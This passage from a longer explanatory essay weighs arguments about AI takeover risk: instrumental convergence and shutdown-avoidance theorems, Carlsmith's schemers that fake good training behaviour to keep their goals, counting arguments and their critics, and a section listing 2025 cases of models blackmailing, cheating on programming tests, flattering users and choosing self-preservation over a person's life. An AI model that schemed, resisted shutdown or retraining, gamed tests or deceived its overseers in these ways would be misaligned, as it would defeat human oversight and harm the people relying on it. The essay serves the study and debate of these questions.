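- **It would remove rivals.** People could build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI with an easy way to prevent that would probably take it.
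- **It would build.** Machines that copy themselves could produce so much waste and heat that the Earth became uninhabitable within months, even if the AI did not regard people as a threat.

MIRI also expects such an AI to resist being switched off or given new goals, since either would usually make its present goal harder to achieve. Agents with different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, a pattern philosophers call *instrumental convergence*.

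If MIRI is right about this, the choice of weighting matters much less. Imagine that all possible goals fall into ten families, such as goals about mathematics, manufacturing or art, and that in each family 95% of the weight belongs to goals that lead an AI to take everything. The total is then 95% whether the ten families have equal weights or one family has nearly all the weight. Only a weighting that favours the harmless goals within the families would change the answer. (Developers hope that training provides one.)

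Much therefore depends on whether such different goals would lead to takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the best-known statement of convergence, argued that agents will probably pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad adds that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments first need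 an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the AI's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as harming people, which matter only to an agent that cares about not harming them. But time, energy and the risk of failure are obstacles to nearly any goal, and greater ability reduces all three.

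### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests convergence by taking the idea of a random goal literally. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and describes its desires by giving every possible history of the world a number, which is higher the better that history satisfies Sia. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires at all and that nobody has managed to shape them. Then he draws the numbers at random under three conditions:

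1. The expected number is the same for every history.
2. A number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
3. The number for one history tells us nothing about the number for any other.

Sia always chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction. Gallow proves from these assumptions that, for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If Sia's only options are exterminating humanity and gardening, the chance of each is 50%.

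With three or more actions the chances can differ, and the first of three biases appears. Let one action lead to a single history for certain, another to either of two histories with equal probability, and another to any of four. If the numbers follow the same bell curve for every history, the spread of possible values for an action is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That gives

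√(1²) = 1, √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71, √(¼² + ¼² + ¼² + ¼²) = 0.5.

Averaging over several histories pulls an action's value towards the middle, whereas a single history can be very good or very bad, and Sia chooses only the best action. Sia's chances of choosing each of the three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%, the same figures as in an illustration Gallow gives. So Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, but only slightly. Gallow also proves that in any choice between three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

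A larger bias is towards having more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, there is a 20% chance that Sia likes the first one best, so there is an 80% chance that it waits.

Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them so that it will certainly choose A. Sia compares one history in which its desires change with the better of two in which they don't. Gallow says only that the chance of Sia keeping its desires is above 50%. If the values Sia gives the three histories all come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three.

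None of these biases leads directly to extinction. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them could depend on how they fight back, which would leave a lot to chance. Other agents also tend to force Sia to make decisions, so it may have fewer choices in a world without them. A preference for more choices doesn't make Sia protect its own life either. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Since most plans involve playing at least once, Sia will probably play.

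Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals.

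### Pairs of plans and first steps

In the online discussion of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, one critic imagined agents with a million steps ahead of them and argued that most would improve their technology or gather resources early on. Gallow replied that Sia, the draft's hypothetical agent, would be biased towards the technological plans because there are more of them, but also biased away from them because their results are harder to foresee. He could not tell which bias would be stronger. He was sure only that, given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

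The critic answered that people who believe in convergence want to predict the first step of the best plan, not which of two plans is better. If a hundred plans are equally likely to be the best, and ninety of them begin with "improve your technology", there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. This is true even though, as Gallow proves, any one of the hundred is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it.

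The critic also revised the example to remove both biases. In the new version, the future is fully predictable, and Sia has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. Improving it only increases how much each later action changes the world, from 0.01 to 0.1.

Whether the larger steps help depends on Gallow's third condition, which several critics attacked. If the numbers for different histories are independent, reaching a distant history is no better than reaching a near one. But under goals as people usually understand them, similar histories get similar numbers. An AI that is pleased with 1,001 paperclips will normally be about as pleased with 1,002. If Sia wants to maximize some quantity and has a million steps, it can raise that quantity by 10,000 without the upgrade and by almost 100,000 with it.

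Gallow's condition therefore removes much of what makes control over the world useful, and his results probably understate how often an agent with recognisable goals would seek that control. But he reasonably answers that he chose the most natural way he knew to spread probability over desires, and that anyone who prefers another should specify it. Another commenter went further and called the phrase "most goals" arbitrary or even incoherent unless it refers to the goals that actual training produces.

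### Shuffled rewards and Dreamland

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in this area, which Thorstad explains in detail. It does not require choosing a single distribution. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Turner and colleagues rearrange the rewards among the states and count how many arrangements favour each action. They prove that when the options one action leads to include a copy of another action's options, at least as many arrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

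Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so only a minority of reward functions make it the best place to settle. Suppose there are five states where an agent could settle, one of them shutdown, and all five have different rewards. A patient agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Shutdown has the highest reward in a fifth of the possible ways to assign the rewards to the states, so the agent avoids it in the other 80%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that "almost all" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown and that the exceptions have practically no probability. With five states the exceptions are 20%, and they become negligible only if the agent has a huge number of other states where it could settle.

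Thorstad uses an example he calls Dreamland to show how fragile such a count is. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. Either developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a clever agent will see that counting one sheep is much like counting another and treat the whole network as a single outcome. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which implies that the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do.

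He also points out that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than seizing the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that their agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. "Power" in their theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks it.

### When power is close to absolute

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence claim with weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Like Gallow, he draws an agent's preferences at random, but he assumes only that no outcome gets special treatment, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't need the agent's attitudes to different outcomes to be independent.

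On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and something more. He proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position lets the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wants, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Gallow had dismissed similar definitions as making the claim true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on what an agent would give up for power, since it will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position where it can do better whatever it wants.

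In real choices, one option rarely offers more of everything than the others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what a random agent will do. In one version of his example, with ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

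| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied with all outcomes but one | 100% | 92% |
| Agent satisfied with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The figures are each agent's chance of getting an outcome that satisfies it. The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the demanding agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind of agent we face, we can't say which option it would see as giving it more power.

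This difficulty nearly disappears when an agent could get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts much less about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and seeking power carries great risks. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be able to get almost absolute power, so MIRI's claim about goals depends on its claim about capabilities.

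Tarsney points out two remaining gaps in his argument. First, he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Second, one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would happily give in to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. An AI and humanity would probably want different things and be less accommodating than the friends, but it remains an open question how far that would lead the AI to disempower people.

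### What counts as a winning ticket

Whether most tickets lose also depends on the prize. MIRI's claim about states of the world is about human life, so surviving is enough to win. Yudkowsky's prediction market on why AI might turn out okay has a higher standard, at least 20% of the value that humanity could have attained. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, sets the bar higher still and asks about a near-best future. Here is how the definitions affect someone with the following, invented, expectations:

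| Future | Probability | Share of attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 40% | 0% |
| People live comfortably on Earth, and an AI uses everything else | 25% | 1% |
| People spread and prosper but waste many opportunities | 25% | 40% |
| Nearly everything goes as well as it could | 10% | 95% |

Her chance of winning is 60% if winning means surviving, 35% if it means an okay outcome and 10% if it means a near-best one. She can truthfully say that most tickets win or that most lose, depending on how she defines winning, without changing her predictions.

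It sounds odd to call the comfortable life on Earth a losing ticket. Someone who loses a lottery keeps the life she had before, minus the price of the ticket, and most people wouldn't call that a disaster. The other side can answer that humanity would permanently lose almost everything it might have achieved, and that people might live at an AI's discretion. Those are reasons to want more than survival, but people in that future would still be alive. A pessimist who goes from "most futures fall short of the best" to "we will probably die" has changed what counts as losing. An argument that good futures are rare because value is easy to lose therefore doesn't support an estimate like MIRI's 90%, which is about everyone dying.

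### Trade and slight concern

Even if an AI ended up with the wrong goals, it might still gain from keeping people. Some optimists appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle David Ricardo used to explain why a country gains from trade even with one that is worse at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one chip or do ten repairs. In the time each takes to do a repair, the AI could make one chip, but the person could make only a tenth of one. If the AI gives the person half a chip for each of ten repairs, it gives up five chips and saves enough time to make ten. The person gets five chips for an hour's work, when she could have made only one.

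MIRI answers that this argument fails when one side would gain more by overpowering the other. In the example, the AI gains five chips an hour from trade. If it could make 20 chips an hour with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would gain more by taking those resources. Ricardo's principle shows that both sides do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger side does better by trading than by stealing. MIRI points out that once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned the surplus animals into glue. It also expects an AI to build more copies of itself rather than employ people as scientists. Trade could still protect people for a while if they were hard to replace or fight, but a superintelligence would be working to make both easier.

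There are still millions of horses, because some people like them. MIRI itself says that once horses were no longer useful, their survival depended on how much people cared about them. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise spare them. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving our share alone. A commenter who defended MIRI's essay mentioned this kind of story, in which fairly nice AIs keep some people in a zoo or leave the Earth alone as a "rounding error". He gave it some chance but called it, along with several other hopeful stories, totally wild.

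This case for optimism is better than the one from trade, since an AI can care about people who are of no use to it. But the concern has to exist, and it has to outweigh what the AI would give up by sparing people. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for cases where an AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would seem a negligible sacrifice to an AI that already controls the solar system. But at the start, the AI's factories and raw materials are on Earth, and MIRI expects construction there to make the planet uninhabitable. To spare people, an AI that cared about them only slightly would have to slow down or build elsewhere at the stage when that would hold it back most.

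A superintelligence would also have to deal with the danger that people build a rival. It could do this without killing anyone, by taking away their advanced computers and watching what they did. If winning the lottery only means staying alive, the survivors would have won, but they would have no say in what happened to the rest of the solar system.

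## Whether training picks an AI's goals at random

Suppose someone could list 1,000 goals that a superintelligence might have, and people could live safely with ten of them. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of an acceptable one is 1%. But developers don't pick an AI's goals blindly from a list. They train the AI, and training could make some goals far more likely than others. If it makes each acceptable goal 200 times as likely as each of the other 990, the chance of an acceptable goal is

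(10 × 200) ÷ (10 × 200 + 990) = 2,000 ÷ 2,990 ≈ 67%.

Suppose 99% of the tickets lose, meaning that 99% of the goals an AI could end up with are unacceptable. If training makes each acceptable goal 99 times as likely as each unacceptable one, the chance of an acceptable goal is 50%. The chance falls below 1% if training makes the unacceptable goals more likely instead. Nobody knows the real figures, so anyone who uses the losing-tickets argument has to say something about how training works.

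A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, calculates its answers using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start them at random values. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then changes them slightly, over and over, in directions that should improve the network's score. At first the score measures how well the network predicts human-written text. Later it may measure whether human raters like its answers or whether it completes a task. This process is nothing like a blind draw, but pessimists stress that if two networks have different goals and behave identically in training, developers can't tell from their scores which one they have.

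### Carlsmith's schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) studies an AI that exploits this limitation. What he calls a *schemer* performs well in training to gain power later. It behaves helpfully to keep developers from changing its goals, not because it shares theirs.

Carlsmith sets out a *strict counting argument* for expecting schemers. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a task. An AI that isn't scheming can score well only if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. But almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to collect coins for now. So most of the goals that lead to a high score belong to schemers, and we should expect training to produce a schemer.

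The strict argument is better than the simpler claim that most goals are bad. Carlsmith compares that claim to saying nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Under the strict argument, developers can narrow down the possibilities, but most of those left are still schemers.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, because it works only if training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that score well. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a man who prefers Mexican food will probably eat at a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith also shows that selection can quickly overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and training a very large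 model may take over a million. However, the steps would have to remove schemer goals in particular, and removing goals that score badly doesn't do that if schemer goals score as well as the others.

Schemers might score worse than other AIs. A schemer has to keep working out how each task serves its long-term goal and whether it has a chance to escape, which uses effort that another AI could spend on the task. And before an AI understands that it is in training, a distant goal would give it no reason to pretend to cooperate, so training would penalise that goal whenever it reduced the AI's reward. Carlsmith also doubts that scheming would always benefit the AI, since training might keep changing its goals however well it performed.

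He is persuaded by a version called the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways makes scheming more plausible but doesn't determine how probable it is. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of an AI that performs well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits the argument is informal and wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because people around him take it seriously.

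He estimates about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human AI is scheming if it pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has learned long real-world tasks through ordinary training methods. This estimate doesn't cover whether such an AI would succeed in taking over.

### Networks that should have memorised

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that learns the general pattern in its examples must give particular answers to new questions, while one that only memorises them can give any answers. There are therefore more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so by this argument we should expect training to produce networks that memorise and fail on anything new.

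They illustrate this with networks that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the possible ways to answer, one in 19,999 gets a given new problem right, and about one in 400 million gets two right. With nearly 100 million new problems, the share that gets more than half of them right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. But networks trained on such examples learn to add new numbers.

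Networks can represent the bad answers, as Belrose and Pope show with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their examples and badly on everything else. These networks were nearly perfect on the examples but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training, with the same possible networks available, found one that got 98.5% of new cases right. The bad networks usually had parameter values similar to those of the good ones.

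Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, and that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parallel does refute the strict argument, since the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training data rather than generalise. But it doesn't support the 0.1% estimate, because rejecting one reason to expect schemers doesn't justify near certainty that there won't be any without evidence that training works against them.

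They offer some evidence of that kind. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of reasoning hard, and a schemer would need such chains. Networks also tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. The first point has weakened since companies began selling models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The second is stronger, but a con man can follow one steady rule about when to act and still change his behaviour abruptly when he sees his chance.

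Carlsmith answers that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been right to take memorisation seriously, and that she would learn little about schemers from discovering that it doesn't happen. He returns to the man choosing a restaurant, this time in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The man went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. That shows he likes golf, but we should still think he probably ate Chinese food.

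The memorisation result counts against scheming only if training disfavours memorisation and scheming for the same reason. If networks learn general patterns because training prefers simple rules, that preference might even favour schemers, since a schemer's long-term goal can be very simple. Carlsmith added that he would be happy to give counting arguments less weight if researchers found direct evidence that training works against schemers.

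### Counting parameters instead of goals

Alexander Turner, whose theorem about shuffled rewards helped make power-seeking a subject of formal study, argues in a separate critique that Carlsmith's argument counts the wrong things. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so one kind of behaviour can be much easier to reach than another. Turner now suggests that his own theorem also relied on an irrelevant counting argument.

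Suppose a tiny network has ten on-off switches as its parameters. If one rule needs only three switches in exact positions, the other seven can be in any position, so 2^7 = 128 settings produce it. If another rule needs all ten in exact positions, only one setting produces it. A random setting is therefore 128 times as likely to produce the first rule, even though counting rules would treat the two as equally likely. Turner cites evidence that a rule's share of the possible settings predicts fairly well how often training finds it. Reviving the argument for schemers would require estimating what share of a huge network's settings produce scheming, and nobody knows how to do that.

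A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that pessimists can accept this. More of a network's possible settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will learn patterns. But the instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A bias toward simplicity could therefore produce a capable AI with an arbitrary goal. The commenter added that this matters only for an AI already able to scheme, because a less capable AI with an arbitrary goal would perform badly.

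Another commenter brought up an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. Both sides can use this result, since it shows that training can produce an unintended goal and also that a few well-chosen examples can correct it. But the researchers could make the correction because they could see where the program went. That method could not have fixed a fault that never showed up in training.

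Turner argues that counting gives practically no reason to think a chatbot will start scheming just because companies make it larger and have people rate its answers. He doesn't claim that giving AI systems the right goals is easy, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which worry him too. That exclusion has become important because companies now train AI systems to carry out long tasks on their own.

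### The near misses

MIRI's case doesn't depend on every goal being equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but gave them a taste for ice cream. They expect training to produce AI systems that behave well for unintended reasons. They argue that many different goals would make an AI enjoy acting nice in some situations. These goals would lead to very different behaviour once the AI became powerful.

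To see how this differs from an even draw, go back to the 1,000 goals and suppose that 20 of the bad ones are near misses, such as wanting people to *look* satisfied. They produce the same behaviour in training as the acceptable goals, so training makes them 200 times as likely too. The chance of an acceptable goal is now

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 4,000 + 970) ≈ 29%.

If developers design tests that eliminate 15 of the near misses, the chance rises to 50%. The dispute is then largely about how many near misses there are and how many of them developers can detect. However, the 970 other bad goals together are still about as likely as the five remaining near misses.

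But an argument from near misses alone doesn't justify extreme confidence, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it. To bring the chance of an acceptable goal back to 1% in the example, the near misses would have to outnumber the acceptable goals by about 99 to one. That is another counting claim, although about a much more relevant list. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges says "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only if Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing the sizes of huge spaces, and he quotes older writing from Yudkowsky's circle that warns about an AI with a randomly generated goal. But he goes too far when he treats their whole case as a belief that goals are picked at random, since an engineer can predict that a badly designed bridge will fail without imagining that someone chose the design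 at random.

Gyges also points out that developers train AI on human writing and build each system from what they learned with earlier ones, so they aren't searching among all possible minds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object in a similar way to comparing training with evolution. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution can shape behaviour only indirectly, through genes that hold much less information than a brain, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where we can expect the child to grow up condemning it.

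Kraus (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody supervised evolution. Engineers can stop training, test the AI and change what they are doing. These abilities help, but only with faults that somebody notices. Precise control over the parameters doesn't help much if the score rewards the wrong thing.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander said that most children come to accept moral rules as their own, and asked Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't. Yudkowsky answered that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at once, along with several other things. Even if up to three of them went as they do in human children, he said, that would not be enough. As with any estimate that combines several steps, each predicted failure needs its own support, and so does the claim that they would happen together.

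The argument about near misses also assumes that "the AI's goal" is a definite thing. Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a trained AI has a separate slot for its goal, which could hold one goal as easily as another. They think it learns many habits, which people may then describe as a goal. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system had enormously many plans to choose from, they expect it would pick something useless, like having staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. Even Soares says in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* that his view doesn't require an AI to be neatly organised around one objective.

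An AI that acts from habit might pursue different things in different situations, so a single draw from 1,000 goals is too simple a model for both sides. Such an AI could be safe in the situations its developers tested and dangerous in new ones. It might also lack the steady purpose that a takeover would require.

How many goals are acceptable also depends on the job. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that strange motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers don't need to build that kind of AI, so they don't need motives that would be safe in one. If 100 of the 1,000 goals were safe enough for a limited job, and training still made each of them 200 times as likely as each of the others, the chance of getting an acceptable goal would be about 96%. This helps only if people keep giving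 AI systems limited jobs.

### An AI that builds stadiums

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, the essay with the absurd inference about a stranger's children, criticizes a different step in MIRI's reasoning. *Diagnostic dilution* means replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one that it implies, then drawing a conclusion that depends on ignoring the specific fact. For example, Bob is a vet, so he can prescribe medicines. People who can prescribe medicines can probably prescribe the human weight-loss drug Ozempic, so Bob probably can too. That conclusion depends on ignoring the fact that Bob is a vet.

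The author thinks MIRI makes the same mistake. An AI that builds football stadiums on its own would have to replace unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide where to spend money, so it would behave as though it has goals. MIRI would reason that agents with goals often have reason to eliminate threats, so the AI will probably try to eliminate people who threaten it. This conclusion comes from thinking about "agents with goals" in general. When we imagine what building a stadium takes, we find nothing that requires eliminating anybody.

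One critic replied with a calculation. Suppose that 99% of all AI systems with goals would eliminate rivals if they could, but only 10% of those that carry out long projects would. Then at most 1% of all the systems are harmless, while 90% of the long-project ones are. The long-project systems can therefore make up at most

1% ÷ 90% ≈ 1.1%

of all systems with goals. The critic found this hard to believe, because an AI that carries out long projects seems like a typical example of an AI with goals. The author answered that any particular long project is a tiny part of that class, so the condition is easy to meet. This brings back the problem of weighting, because "typical" depends on which AI systems with goals we have in mind, and MIRI and the author have different ones in mind.

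The same critic had first objected that the essay skipped the part of MIRI's case about instilling goals. The critic argued that developers who wanted an AI to build stadiums legally might accidentally get one that builds them by any means, such as threatening the mayor for a permit. The author replied that his own objection to MIRI concerns an earlier step. He assumed only that the AI built stadiums, not that it had the right goal, and he thinks MIRI must first show why a slightly wrong goal would make such a system ruthless.

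He considers two ways to fill the gap. First, an AI that builds stadiums while under cyber or military attack would need to deal with threats, which he regards as a legitimate worry. Second, a capable AI might pick up the habits of ruthless agents even though its job didn't require them. He doubts this, because developers could assemble the stadium builder from smaller systems whose behaviour they know, or train it in an accurate simulation and watch what it does. Another commenter on the essay objected that both methods suit stadiums because humans already know how to build them. Nobody could make an accurate simulation of eliminating all diseases, so for a task like that, developers would have to trust an AI that only looked right in training. MIRI's worry is more convincing for such tasks than for building football stadiums.

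### How AI systems misbehaved in 2025

Actual AI systems provide some evidence about how training distributes the chances. Barnett and colleagues go through six examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give in the online supplement to their book:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several companies' models chose to let a person die to save themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had set up.
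- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- xAI's Grok made violently antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusions, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we should expect if AI systems have strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are sadly familiar in people rather than alien, and that AI systems rarely behave this way.

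The failures do look human, but a human-like goal can still be a losing ticket. The examples are strong evidence against an even draw, though. If training picked evenly from all possible goals, a failure would hardly ever look like flattery or cheating on a test. Most of these failures resemble something that developers rewarded by mistake or that was in the training text. Flattery pleases the people who rate answers, cheating can earn a high score, and the internet contains a lot of antisemitism. We would expect failures like these if training strongly favours goals close to the intended one, including some near misses.

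*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* also describes a limit to the misbehaviour. Programming assistants sometimes cheat on the tests that check their code, so they seem to want code that passes. But an assistant that wanted this above all else could also talk users into easier tasks or quietly change the requirements. The author had used these systems a lot and had never seen that. On the blackmail cases, he notes that the AI had been instructed to put its goal above everything else, though he also sees weak evidence that newer models, which can handle longer tasks, do this more often.

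Barnett and colleagues' best evidence for optimism is ordinary use. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people talk to AI systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendly words are little evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brought cookies to the office has poisoned them. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and we know much less about what a new kind of AI will do when it has something to gain.

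How much good behaviour should reassure us depends on how well a schemer could hide. Suppose we start with Carlsmith's 25% probability of scheming, and assume that an AI with acceptable goals does something alarming in 1% of tests while a schemer does so in 5%. One clean test lowers the probability of scheming only to about 24%, but one alarming result raises it to about 63%. A hundred clean tests would lower it to about 0.5% if the tests were independent. They might not be, because a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. Barnett and colleagues complain that MIRI's theory fits any observation. The calculation suggests that good behaviour can count against the theory, but only if researchers can find tests that a schemer wouldn't recognise.

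### From today's systems to superintelligence

Optimists can't assume that good behaviour will continue. Many AI systems so far may have been unable to scheme or had no opportunity worth taking, so their good behaviour doesn't show what an AI would do if it could scheme successfully. Training is also changing. A system that learns by completing tasks over days or weeks may acquire longer-term goals than one that learned by answering questions, and Carlsmith thinks training on shorter tasks could reduce the risk of scheming.

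Pessimists have a similar problem when they generalize from the failures. Developers can often correct a score that rewards flattery or cheating, as the researchers did with the coin. An AI that understands people better may also make fewer mistakes about what they want. The blackmail happened in a situation built to provoke it, so it shows that a model can act this way but not how often it would elsewhere. The same fault might cause a disaster in a superintelligence, but only if it survived every improvement made before then.

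Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't explained why they expect a sharp divide between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. He suggests they may expect machine intelligence to rise sharply past some threshold, as human intelligence did after our brains grew several times larger than a chimpanzee's. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a jump. They use Microsoft as an example of an intermediate level of power, because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. AI systems with that much power might try to resist control in some circumstances and fail, and developers could learn from those failed attempts.

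A schemer in that position would have to decide whether to wait. If it expects its developers to replace it soon with an AI that has different goals, it has a reason to act early, even though they could still stop it. If it expects its successors to have much the same goals, it can behave well and leave the takeover to them. Similar goals across AI systems are one of the possibilities that worry Carlsmith most, because a long record of good behaviour would then be much less reassuring.

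## What doubt about one's own reasoning does to the estimate

Optimists and pessimists about AI training both rely on long chains of reasoning, and either chain could contain a mistake. People mostly raise this point against high estimates of the risk. They argue that nobody is good at predicting new technology, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% is overconfident and should lower the estimate.

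*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the reasoning behind a probability estimate is itself sound. Its effect on the estimate is a matter of arithmetic. Let r be the chance that the reasoning is sound, p(in) the probability of catastrophe if it is, and p(out) the probability of catastrophe if it is not. The overall probability is then

P = r × p(in) + (1 − r) × p(out).

Suppose her reasoning gives 99% and she is 80% sure of it. If she thinks catastrophe would still have a 54% chance were her reasoning wrong, her overall estimate should be

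0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90.

If she thinks it would have only a 1% chance, the answer is about 0.79. Here are some other combinations, all with a p(in) of 99%:

| Chance that the reasoning is sound | p(out) = 1% | p(out) = 50% | p(out) = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 89% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| 10% | 11% | 55% | 91% |

In the bottom row she is nearly certain that she has made a mistake, yet her estimate could be anything from 11% to 91%. Admitting that she may be wrong doesn't determine her new estimate, because that also depends on what she expects to happen if she is wrong.

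### Alice and Bob

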